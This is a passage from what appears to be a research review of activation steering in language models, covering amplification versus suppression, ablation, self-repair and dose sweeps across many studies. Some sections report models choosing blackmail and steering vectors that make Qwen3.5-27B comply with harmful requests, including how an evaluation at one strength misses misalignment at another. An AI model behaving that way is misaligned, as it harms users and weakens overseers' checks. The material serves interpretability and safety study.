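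Projecting the decision direction out of all 48 layers brought blackmail down to 0%, but all fifteen outputs were the same few junk tokens repeated up to the length limit. Ablating random directions also broke the model in three of five draws. The 0% therefore reflects a breakdown, like the zero at +2, and doesn't show that the model needs this direction to choose blackmail.

The failure is surprising because the decision and desperation directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, directions with an average similarity of 0.69 to the steering vector produced 91% of its effect at an equal dose. If Gemma behaves similarly, the remaining difference in direction is unlikely to explain the failure. A more likely explanation is that the researcher steered the two directions at different layers and with pushes of different sizes.

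### Effects that do not depend on the sign

Two-sided sweeps provide another check on non-specific effects because they let us split the changes at +α and −α into a directional part, which reverses with the sign, and a shared part, which does not. The directional part is half the difference between the two changes, and the shared part is their average. When Luo and colleagues reversed their vector, the effect went from +4.23 to −3.90, so the directional part is 4.07 and the shared part only 0.17. Over many random directions, the directional parts cancel out because v and −v are equally likely, so the random directions' average effect of 1.12 is all shared.

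*How Far Can You Steer?* reports results on both sides for four models and seven behaviours. In multiple-choice tests, the steering vectors moved answers in the intended direction while three kinds of control averaged near zero. That average covers pushes meant to raise a behaviour and pushes meant to lower it, so a shared effect would cancel out of it. For three behaviours, another language model also graded free-form answers from 0 to 4:

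| Behaviour | Negative | Unsteered | Positive | Directional part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The shared parts are similar in size, but only sycophancy's directional part is larger than its shared part. Steering with either sign lowered refusal and raised hallucination (invented information), as general damage to the model might. Limited room on the scale probably doesn't explain this, because all three unsteered scores are near the middle. The split is approximate because the researcher chose the positive and negative coefficients separately, and they may differ in size.

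### Coherence and the concept at each end

In additive steering, the sign of the coefficient can't cause an asymmetry. Adding −2 times the desperation vector is the same operation as adding +2 times its reverse, a "calm" vector. If the researcher had reversed the vector, the text would have broken down at −2 instead. Any asymmetry must come from where the activations start and what lies in each direction from there.

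Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found the same pattern as the Gemma study on a larger scale. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate. For every persona in both models, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified the persona than when they suppressed it. They attribute the collapse to pushing the model towards text unlike anything it normally writes. But all six vectors run from neutral to extreme behaviour, so positive coefficients always lead to the rarer kind of text. A vector between two equally common kinds of text would test this explanation better.

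Their results also cast doubt on the sweet spot in the Claude 3 Sonnet sweep, which relied on multiple-choice tests. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% even at strengths where the models' free-form text had become incoherent.

Calm can be the harder end to reach. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered story continuations along a calm–storm direction. Moving from calm to storm was easy, but the reverse was harder. This doesn't contradict the Gemma result, because the study compared how well the steering changed the style, not how soon the text broke down. The two ends of a direction can differ on both measures.

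### A neuron for social distance

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) steered a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B while the model played a friend chatting by text. They found the neuron by comparing activations on eight pairs of guarded and eager replies. Changing its activation adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so this is additive steering along the neuron's output direction. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical residual stream vector.

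Positive doses made replies more distant and negative doses made them warmer. Three language models rated distance from 1 to 5. In short dialogues, the average rating was 3.29 at +0.3, 1.58 without steering and 1.46 at −0.3. Nearly all of the change was on the positive side, probably in large part because the character was already friendly, so its rating could fall by at most 0.58 but could rise by 3.42. In early tests, a dose of −0.6 did produce effusive warmth.

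Coherence also differed between the two sides. Steering the chosen neuron cost the text some coherence at +0.5 but left it coherent at −0.5. Steering a random neuron in the same layer made the text collapse at −0.5, though ratings stayed close to the unsteered ones elsewhere in the sweep. The random neuron was not chosen for any concept, so a difference in coherence between the two sides is not in itself evidence about the steered concept. Each point covers only 12 replies, and a fair control would need several random neurons, each tested at both signs.

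Steering random neurons also made replies somewhat more distant. For three random neurons at +0.3, the increase was 6% to 48% of the chosen neuron's, depending on the neuron and the rater. Steering the chosen neuron also made the character sometimes avoid questions. When asked for 9 times 6, it gave the answer in one of three trials at +0.3 and sometimes replied "Who cares about math". The unsteered model answered correctly in all three trials, and the model with random neurons steered did so in eight of nine.

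### Sycophancy against a band of random vectors

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B as the logit difference in favour of the answer that matches the user's opinion. They compared a difference-of-means sycophancy vector with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They plotted their sweeps against a band of results from ten random vectors at each coefficient.

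In Gemma, the effects of the critical-role vectors were outside the band for random vectors by coefficient +1000 and furthest from it at +2000. At +2000, the Skeptic vector lowered the logit difference by 0.71, while random vectors lowered it by an average of 0.15. In Qwen, random vectors lowered the logit difference by 0.76 at +200 and by 1.10 at −200. Their effect at −200 was more than half that of the sycophancy vector, which lowered it by 1.97.

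Averaged over both signs, Qwen's random vectors lowered the logit difference by 0.93. A non-specific effect of this size can create a false asymmetry. Suppose a vector would otherwise move the logit difference by 1 in either direction. With the non-specific drop added, suppression would measure −1.93 and amplification +0.07, so the vector would seem to work in only one direction.

The researchers expected roles such as Peacekeeper and Pacifist to increase sycophancy, but in Gemma the conformist roles raised the logit difference by only 0.03 on average. Gemma gave the sycophantic answer 59.7% of the time without steering, so it had room to increase, and a ceiling doesn't explain the small effect. A more likely reason is that the conformist vectors are not the opposites of the critical ones. In Gemma, the Judge vector is more similar to Peacekeeper (cosine 0.65) than to either of the other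 critical roles.

Qwen is a poor test of amplification because its unsteered rate of 84% leaves little room for an increase, and the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself at +500. The logit difference has no such ceiling, so measuring it across a full sweep could still show whether amplification works.

Two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy with positive coefficients in Gemma and negative ones in Qwen. Steering towards a role therefore has no fixed effect on sycophancy across models, even when the vectors share a name and a construction method.

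### Steering towards and away from English

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used directions that connect two languages that a model writes fluently. The study steered models from English to Chinese or Spanish and back, over many layers and strengths. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and had a repetition rate below 0.5. The table gives the share of successful outputs.

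| Model | Other language | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Chinese | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chinese | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

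Steering towards English was easier in all eight settings. A difference in headroom explains at most a small part of this, because each sweep started from text in the language it steered away from. In Qwen 3.5 2B, for example, 89% of the characters were Chinese before steering towards English, and almost none were Chinese before steering towards Chinese.

Scoring in the Chinese experiments may be biased towards English because it measured language by the share of Chinese characters. Garbled text in Latin letters would count as English unless it was repetitive. The Spanish experiments used a language classifier instead and still showed an advantage for English, so scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

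The random controls suggest another contributor. In Qwen 3.5 2B, random vectors of equal length had little effect. At one layer, steering towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 87%. But some larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English when steered with random vectors. English seems to be a fallback for these models when something disturbs their activations. The disturbance caused by steering would then strengthen the effect of steering towards English and weaken the effect of steering away from it.

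Neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish, so the asymmetry seems specific to English rather than general to language steering. Training data are a plausible cause, since models are often trained on more English than any other language. But the amount of English may not be the only factor, because the largest gap was in Qwen 3.5 9B, whose Chinese developer, Alibaba, presumably trained it on a lot of Chinese text. None of these experiments varied the training data. Training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages would show whether the easier direction depends on the mixture.

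## Removing a concept by subtraction, zeroing or gating

Srivastav's language experiments steered away from English by steering towards Chinese or Spanish. Researchers who want to remove a concept often have no replacement in mind. They subtract the concept's direction, set its neurons to zero or project that direction out. These operations can fail in ways that have no obvious counterpart in amplification, and these failures are the strongest evidence that suppression needs its own methods.

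### Subtraction raises unrelated words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained from the start to represent labelled concepts. Most steering directions are estimates that researchers extract from a finished model, but Steerling has a vector K_c for each concept and uses it to make predictions. If suppressing a concept fails, the failure is therefore hard to attribute to a badly estimated direction.

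To steer, the researchers rescale K_c to length one, call the result e_c, and add γe_c to the hidden state at a series of layers. A matrix W then turns the final hidden state into logits, so the concept's direct effect on the logit of token v is

a_c(v) = W_v · e_c,

where W_v is the row of W for that token. For the concept "academic and commercial publishing", a_c is positive for publishing words. It is negative for some unrelated tokens, because in a vocabulary of about 100,000 some rows will point away from almost any direction.

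Subtracting the concept from the logits with strength s gives

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s·a_c(v).

Where a_c(v) is negative, this raises the logit. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the publishing concept, publishing words became less likely, but anti-aligned tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this with a ReLU gate, which ignores negative alignments:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s·ReLU(a_c(v)).

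As an illustration, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 3, 1 and 2, and s = 2.

| Token | Alignment a_c | Unsteered | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | 2 | 66.5% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| "problem" | −1.5 | 9.0% | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| "house" | 0 | 24.5% | 11.8% | 70.5% |

Plain subtraction makes "problem" almost the only output. With the gate, "problem" also becomes more likely, but only because "journal" becomes less likely. "Problem" stays 0.37 times as likely as "house", as it was before steering. The gate leaves "journal" slightly more likely than plain subtraction does, so the gate needs a larger s to suppress "journal" equally.

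Amplification uses the same arithmetic in reverse, so adding the concept lowers "problem" instead of raising it. This does no harm when the aim is to get publishing words, whereas the side effect of subtraction changes the whole output.

Guide Labs' method also pushes the hidden state along −e_c, which the gate doesn't affect. Unless later processing cancels that push, it reaches the same matrix W and raises the logits of anti-aligned tokens again. The rule for choosing γ, γ = τ / max a_c(v), doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps amplification from raising any token's logit by more than τ per injection. If a_c runs from −3 to 2 and τ is 4, γ = 2 raises the most aligned token's logit by 4, but γ = −2 raises the most anti-aligned token's logit by 6.

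Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem and the fix with one concept. Their steering scores cover only amplification, so they don't show how thoroughly gated suppression removes a concept from whole passages or how much it lowers the quality of the text. A gate on logits also acts on words rather than meanings. It would lower the logit for "journal" in a sentence about somebody's diary, and the model could still describe publishing in words that don't align with the concept.

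### Language neurons at zero, at a low percentile and at their maximum

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tested suppression and amplification on the same neurons. They picked out neurons that are active mostly on text in one language or a few. Then they gave the model factual sentences in a different language and overwrote the activations of those neurons in one of several ways:

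- **Zero** sets each neuron to 0.
- **10th percentile** sets it to a value near the bottom of its activations.
- **Maximum** sets it to the highest activation it reaches in the sentence that the model is processing.
- **Above maximum** adds that highest value to whatever the activation already is.
- **Own-language maximum** sets it to the highest sentence average that the researchers recorded on text in the neuron's own language. A variant uses the median.

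To score an intervention, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer in the neurons' language with that of the same answer in the language of the prompt. The score is the share of questions on which the intervention moved this difference towards the neurons' language. Suppression should bring it close to 0% and amplification close to 100%. These are some of the results for Indonesian prompts, in per cent:

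| Model | Neurons | 10th percentile | Zero | Maximum | Above maximum | Own-language maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 9.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | French | 14.6 | 60.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Russian | 1.6 | 18.9 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | English | 33.5 | 84.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | French | 7.6 | 84.9 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
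| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Russian | 0.5 | 2.7 | 90.3 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | English | 5.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 100.0 |

Setting Gemma's English neurons to zero moved it towards the English answer on every question. Across three models and 14 languages, zeroing moved most answers towards the language it was supposed to remove in 17 of the 42 model-language pairs, all involving European languages written in the Latin alphabet. Setting the neurons to their 10th percentile value instead did not do this in any pair.

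A likely explanation is that these neurons can go below zero. The models use the activation functions SiLU and GELU, which turn negative inputs into small negative outputs, as low as about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU. An English neuron probably has a slightly negative value on most Indonesian text, so setting it to zero would raise it. The 10th percentile would then be the only setting in the table that actually suppresses the neurons. Publishing the neurons' resting values would show whether this explanation is right.

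Srivastav found that some models drift towards English when something disturbs their activations. This drift can't fully explain the English rows, because the 10th-percentile setting disturbs the same neurons and moves answers away from English.

Going above the maximum rarely helped. It scored higher than the maximum itself in 4 of the 42 combinations, the same in 13 and lower in 25. The score counts only which way each answer moved, so a larger effect in the same direction would not raise it.

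Setting neurons to their maximum can also be a low dose, because the maximum depends on the text it is taken from. A Tamil neuron may barely respond to any word of an Indonesian sentence. Setting Qwen's Tamil neurons to their highest value in that sentence moved only 1% of answers towards Tamil, while a value taken from Tamil text moved all of them. The Indonesian maximum also moved answers away from Tamil, which is odd because it can only raise the neurons. Perhaps overwriting any neurons with a constant hurts Tamil answers more than Indonesian ones. Running the same settings on random neurons would show how much of each score comes from disturbance alone.

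The study tested ability only under amplification, so it doesn't compare the risks of suppressing neurons with those of amplifying them. Amplifying the neurons for a language other than the test's lowered accuracy on XWinograd, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, by an average of 3.4 to 7.2 percentage points in six models. Amplifying the neurons for the test language changed accuracy by at most about one point.

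### Why negative features did harm

A researcher can also try to strengthen a trait by suppressing its opposites. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in Gemma 2 2B in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They compared sparse-autoencoder features between examples with and without a trait, and listed the features most active on the desired examples (positive features) and those most active on the undesired ones (negative features). From these lists they built a single steering vector meant to raise the positive features and lower the negative ones.

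Adding many negative features made the output worse, especially when the vector had few positive ones. The researchers ended up using no negative features, and their method then beat three rivals on eight of nine tasks in this model.

The researchers attribute the result to the many ways text can lack a concept. For praise, the positive features were mostly closely related concepts, such as encouragement, good wishes and admiration. The negative features included criticism, crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. Suppressing all of them removes language a model may need for an ordinary sentence. The negative list also depended heavily on which undesired examples they chose, as expected if text without praise has no single typical form.

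The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two tasks, with ten samples for each combination of positive and negative features. The positive list was also somewhat mixed, since its strongest entry was sentence openers and it included mathematical notation.

Dilution could explain the same result. Soo and colleagues rescale the list of target features to a fixed total before building the vector. With one positive feature for praise (weight 3.13) and ten negative ones (total weight 12.91), the positive feature makes up 20% of the target. Adding the negative features therefore cuts the dose of praise by four fifths. If dilution is the cause, the damage should be worst with few positive features, and their results match this. Holding the positive part constant while adding negative features would separate dilution from the harm of suppression itself.

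### Compensation after ablation

Suppression can also fail because later components sometimes make up for part of the effect that an ablation removes. Researchers call this self-repair.

An early example of compensation after ablation came from GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. When researchers ablated the attention heads that copy the name to the output, other heads partly took over that function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B.

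They used a toy model to show why ablation alone is hard to interpret. An input u sets a component x = u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is what later components add. In the first case, f = −x, so later components always cancel x. In the second, f = 0 when x is intact and f = u when x is set to zero, so later components replace x only when it is removed. If u = 5, y is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second, whether or not x is set to zero. Ablation therefore has no effect on the output in either case, although the mechanisms differ.

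Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of self-repair to normalisation. Removing a component shortens the residual-stream vector, and rescaling then enlarges what is left. Another part came from a few neurons that normally counteract a component and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

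Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and they reached this view by replacing ablation with a dose sweep. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each statement with a partner of the opposite kind. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then moved the core to

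a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. At λ = 1 the core keeps its natural value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about truth, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

Zero ablation is an arbitrary dose on this scale because it can suppress a signal on one prompt and amplify it on another. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and λ = +2 on the false statement, which strengthens it.

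If later components switched on only when the core failed, their contribution to the verdict would stay level and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues instead found nearly straight lines,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

in 68 of the 81 later components they could test. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±½ well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the component pulls against the core even in the unmodified model and eases off as the core weakens. One such counterweight in Gemma 2 9B went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 logits to supporting it by 3.9. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

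Other researchers describe backups as dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing a main group of components, then ranking the rest by how much more it matters to ablate each one after that removal. It applies the method to GPT-2 and eight other models. The two accounts may be compatible. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 looks dormant at λ = 1 because it contributes nothing there. It contributes 0.5 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = −1, but it doesn't switch on at any point.

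### What compensation does to the lower half of the curve

The two kinds of compensation should produce different curves. Suppose the core adds 5λ to the verdict and a counterweight subtracts 2λ, for a total of 3λ. Lowering the core from λ = 1 to λ = 0 then lowers the verdict by 3 points instead of 5. The curve is still straight, but shallower than it would be without the counterweight. A researcher who ablates the core would underestimate its importance by two fifths.

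Ahmad and colleagues found that the counterweights respond linearly only between λ = 1 and λ = −1 and level off beyond this range. In the example, a counterweight that stayed at +2 would leave a total of −13 at λ = −3, where the straight line predicts −9. Suppression would be weak at first, then strengthen rapidly past the edge of the natural range.

If a backup switched on at some level inside that range, the trait would fall as the component weakened, then stop falling or even recover. A fitted suppression curve would have a smaller maximum effect, and no dose applied to that one component could make up the difference. This pattern would be good evidence for a second regime below coefficient zero. Ahmad and colleagues didn't find it, but they looked on only one task, which had a one-word answer.

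### Resistance to amplification

The dose sweep in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* never takes λ above 1, so it can't show whether counterweights also resist a core that is stronger than normal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, tested both directions on whole layers instead of single neurons. In five of seven model families, they found that each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this.

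They then scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size and measured how the next layer responded. As the contribution grew, the next layer's output opposed it more, roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output shifted to point in the same direction as the missing contribution, mostly in early layers. Something like compensation therefore also counteracts amplification, and near the natural level it appears to be the same process that compensates for removal.

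This is expected because a layer's response to a small push Δ is approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix of the layer's sensitivities, so reversing the push reverses the response. If the next layer cancels three quarters of a small upward push, it also cancels three quarters of an equally small downward one. How much of a push is cancelled or reinforced depends on the direction of the vector. Along the main components of the previous layer's output, Patrawala and colleagues found that responses, as multiples of the push, clustered around −1 (complete cancellation) and 0.5 (reinforcement). A push of 4 would end up as 0 in the first case and 6 in the second.

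Correction starts to weaken when the contribution exceeds twice its normal size. The researchers suggest that this may be why feature steering often needs such large doses, since the added amount has to overcome the correction. Complete removal can't overcome it this way because it changes a contribution by exactly 100%, whereas subtraction can change it by more. This could make ablation seem easier to correct than amplification when the real difference is the size of the change. These results don't show how much of a steering vector remains after correction, because cosine similarity measures angles, and nobody has yet run the same test on a steered concept.

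Models can also resist steering more slowly, through the text they generate. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models with features unrelated to the task. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. The rate was only 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often. Setting 26 related features to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts by a quarter. This kind of resistance may apply mainly to amplification, because an intruding topic is easier to notice in an answer than a missing one.

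### Faulty operators or a separate regime

These failures may come from the particular operations used rather than from a different mechanism for suppression. The three-token example shows how an operation can make it look as if there is a separate regime. As in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, the log-odds of "journal" change at a rate that depends on which other tokens remain. The rate is 3.5 under strong subtraction, which leaves mostly "problem", and 2 under strong addition, where "house" remains more likely than "problem". A plot of the log-odds across the full range of steering strengths would therefore bend.

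Using the ReLU gate in both directions removes the bend. The gate treats "problem" and "house" alike, so the rate is exactly 2 at every coefficient. If there were several publishing words with different alignments, some curvature would return, but it would no longer come from promoting unrelated words.

The same objection undermines most of the other evidence. Zero was probably the wrong value to set language neurons to, and setting them to a low natural value worked. Dilution may explain the harm from negative features. The failed ablation in Gemma 3 12B looks like general damage to the model. Counterweights follow one straight line through the natural range.

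Text can lack a concept in many ways, and this is harder to attribute to the choice of operator, because no operator gives "not praise" a centre. Even with the gate, strong amplification in the three-token example leaves only "journal", while strong suppression leaves "problem" and "house" in their original proportions, which is ordinary text minus one topic. A well-designed suppression should therefore damage coherence less than an equally strong amplification, although plain subtraction can damage it more. None of these studies ran the sweep needed to test this, which would apply one gated operator at both signs and score the trait and coherence on the same outputs.

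## Sweeps in which more steering gives less of the trait

Strong steering sometimes produces less of a trait than moderate steering. The model's behaviour may have reversed, which would mean a change of regime on the amplification side, or the text may have become incoherent. A graph of the trait alone looks the same in both cases.

### Fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B

Bas and Novak (2025) ran the broadest sweep of this kind in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, which also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours, at coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

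Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance scores fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. Trait scores therefore declined while the model was losing the ability to write sensible answers, and a judge will give incoherent answers low scores for a trait such as agreeableness. But Bas and Novak averaged the three scores separately, so their results don't show whether the answers that still made sense expressed more of the trait or less.

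For most behaviours, the trait score had a negative slope over the sweep, but this slope is weak evidence about the effect of small doses. For example, a score could climb from 20 at coefficient 1 to 80 at coefficient 4, then drop by 5 points per unit to reach zero at coefficient 20. The best-fit straight line would fall by about 3 points per unit, even though the score rose by 20 points per unit up to coefficient 4.

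A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, increased with stronger steering. Breakdown of the text could also explain this, because double spacing can persist after the text stops making sense. Counting double spaces separately in coherent and incoherent outputs would test this explanation.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with prompting. These are the average trait scores for four of their five types of behaviour:

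| Type of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth type, style cues, varied widely. Double spacing worked, but capital letters often scored below the baseline.

This ranking conflicts with the paper's description of the sweep, in which persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. The two rankings may come from different coefficients. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both, so the rise and fall is better established than the order of the behaviours.

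The position of the peak also depends on how many examples are used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors made from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Bas and Novak say the larger samples reduced noise. They also report that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew. Unless they rescaled the vectors, the same coefficient then gave a smaller push, which alone would move the peak to a higher coefficient.

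### Misaligned answers in Qwen3.5-27B

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, can make it harmful on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can cause it too. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's on the same prompts. They added the average difference to the original model's activations.

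The sweep of strengths steered the first 16 layers and used 313 harmful requests. An answer counted as misaligned only if it complied with the request and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

| Strength α | Misaligned | Coherent, not misaligned | Below the coherence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.3%) | 312 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 (8.6%) | shown only on a graph | shown only on a graph |
| 2.5 | 117 (37.4%) | shown only on a graph | shown only on a graph |
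| 3 | 40 (12.8%) | 23 | 250 |
| 5 | 0 (0%) | 4 | 309 |

The model gives one misaligned answer at strength 1, but the unsteered model sometimes gives as many. Misalignment then peaks at strength 2.5 and disappears by strength 5.

Most of the drop in misaligned answers, from 117 to 40 at strength 3, follows from the loss of coherence. An answer must be coherent to count as misaligned, and only 63 were coherent at that strength, so the count would have fallen by at least 54 even if every coherent answer had been harmful. At strength 5, the count could not have exceeded 4.

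Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate was 0.3% at strength 1 and 63% at strength 3. At strength 2.5, at least 117 answers were coherent, which puts the rate between 37% and 100%. The rate may therefore have risen or fallen between 2.5 and 3.

None of the four coherent answers at strength 5 was misaligned, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the rate had stayed at 63%. This looks like a real reversal, but the four answers are just over 1% of the original answers and may come from the requests on which steering had the least effect, so they can't represent the other 309.

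Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline as a return to safe behaviour. One output at strength 3 began with the same formatting tag four times in a row, and one at strength 5 began with markers that normally end a text. An evaluator who tested only strength 5 would record no harmful answers and miss the danger at half that strength.

They also decline to claim a phase transition, meaning an abrupt switch from one state to another. An ordinary logistic curve, whose log-odds rise at a constant rate, could produce the whole increase in misaligned answers. The log-odds of a misaligned answer rose by 3.4 between strengths 1 and 2, and by 3.7 per unit between 2 and 2.5, although the first figure depends on a single answer.

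The coherence score also covers relevance to the request, so the last column may mix nonsense with readable text on the wrong subject. The counts seem to depend on details of the experiment as well. Steering layers 22 to 25 at a strength of 3 produced 73 misaligned answers in the paper's main comparison and 105 in its comparison of layers.

As a control, Cao and colleagues built vectors from a model trained on secure code and applied them at layers 22 to 25 with a strength of 3. On the same 313 requests, all the answers were coherent and none was misaligned, so adding vectors made in this way doesn't always cause misalignment. The researchers didn't match the lengths of the vectors, though, so the secure-code vectors may have left coherence intact because they were shorter.

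### Straight lines in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found no such peak. They built vectors for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and used them to steer 14 models in both directions. A straight line fitted the response well in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

The range of doses largely explains the difference. Yu and colleagues measured dose as a fraction of the typical length of the residual-stream vector and tested 0, ±0.05, ±0.10 and ±0.20. They stopped at 0.20 to preserve the models' abilities, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points within that range. The best dose in the Eiffel Tower project was about 0.5 on the same scale.

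The effects were also small. On a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5, the slopes for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were 1.42 and 2.62 points per unit of dose, so a dose of 0.20 moved the ratings by about 0.3 and 0.5 points. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over such a short range. Chat training raised the slope in these two models, from 0.41 in Llama and 0.13 in Mistral, but reduced it by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models.

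These scores could not have revealed a breakdown in the models' output, because the models never wrote any text. Yu and colleagues took each model's logits for the five possible ratings, converted them into probabilities that add up to one, and calculated the average rating. This gives a plausible score between 1 and 5 even if nonsense tokens were much more probable than any of the ratings.

For each combination, they tried every layer, kept those where a straight line fit the response with an R² of at least 0.90, and chose the one with the steepest positive slope. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.) Only two of the 70 combinations had no such layer: care and authority in the chat version of Qwen3-30B. In the other 68, this quality filter could have passed over any number of layers with curved responses. Almost every model has a layer with a nearly straight response,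 but that response may not be typical of the model's layers.

An R² of 0.90 is also compatible with a large difference between suppression and amplification. If amplification moved the rating three times as far per unit as suppression, an ordinary straight-line fit to these seven doses would still have an R² of 0.92 and pass the filter. With a twofold difference, R² would be 0.96. Forcing the line through zero would make the test stricter, but the twofold case would still be right at the threshold. Good straight-line fits therefore rule out a pronounced peak at the chosen layers, but not a bend at zero. Fitting a separate slope to each side of zero would test for a bend directly.

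### Small gains on MMLU

The best candidate for hormesis, in which low and high doses have opposite effects, is a side effect of steering, not a change in the target trait. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of steering, on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally did more harm to abilities and safety, but at low strengths some methods improved scores on unrelated tasks.

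Yang and colleagues checked this in the 2-billion-parameter model by reversing the sign of the doses. Some small positive doses had raised MMLU accuracy, but the gains vanished or became losses with the sign reversed. The researchers attribute the gains to an interaction between the steered concept and the tested ability.

Chance could still explain these decreases. Each dose's score comes from 10,000 answers (20 questions for each of 500 concepts), so its standard error is about half a percentage point.

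The full sweeps contain more than 250 combinations of method and dose. If each had a 2.5% chance of looking better than the unsteered model by accident, about six would.

Reversing the sign rules out the explanation that any weak disturbance helps, but it does not test for this kind of luck. Small opposite pushes change the log-odds of each answer by roughly equal and opposite amounts, so a vector that happens to favour the right answers on a particular set of questions will favour the wrong ones when reversed. Running the same questions again would not test for luck either, because the suite reads MMLU answers straight from the logits and would reproduce a lucky gain exactly. Separating luck from a real effect would take new questions.

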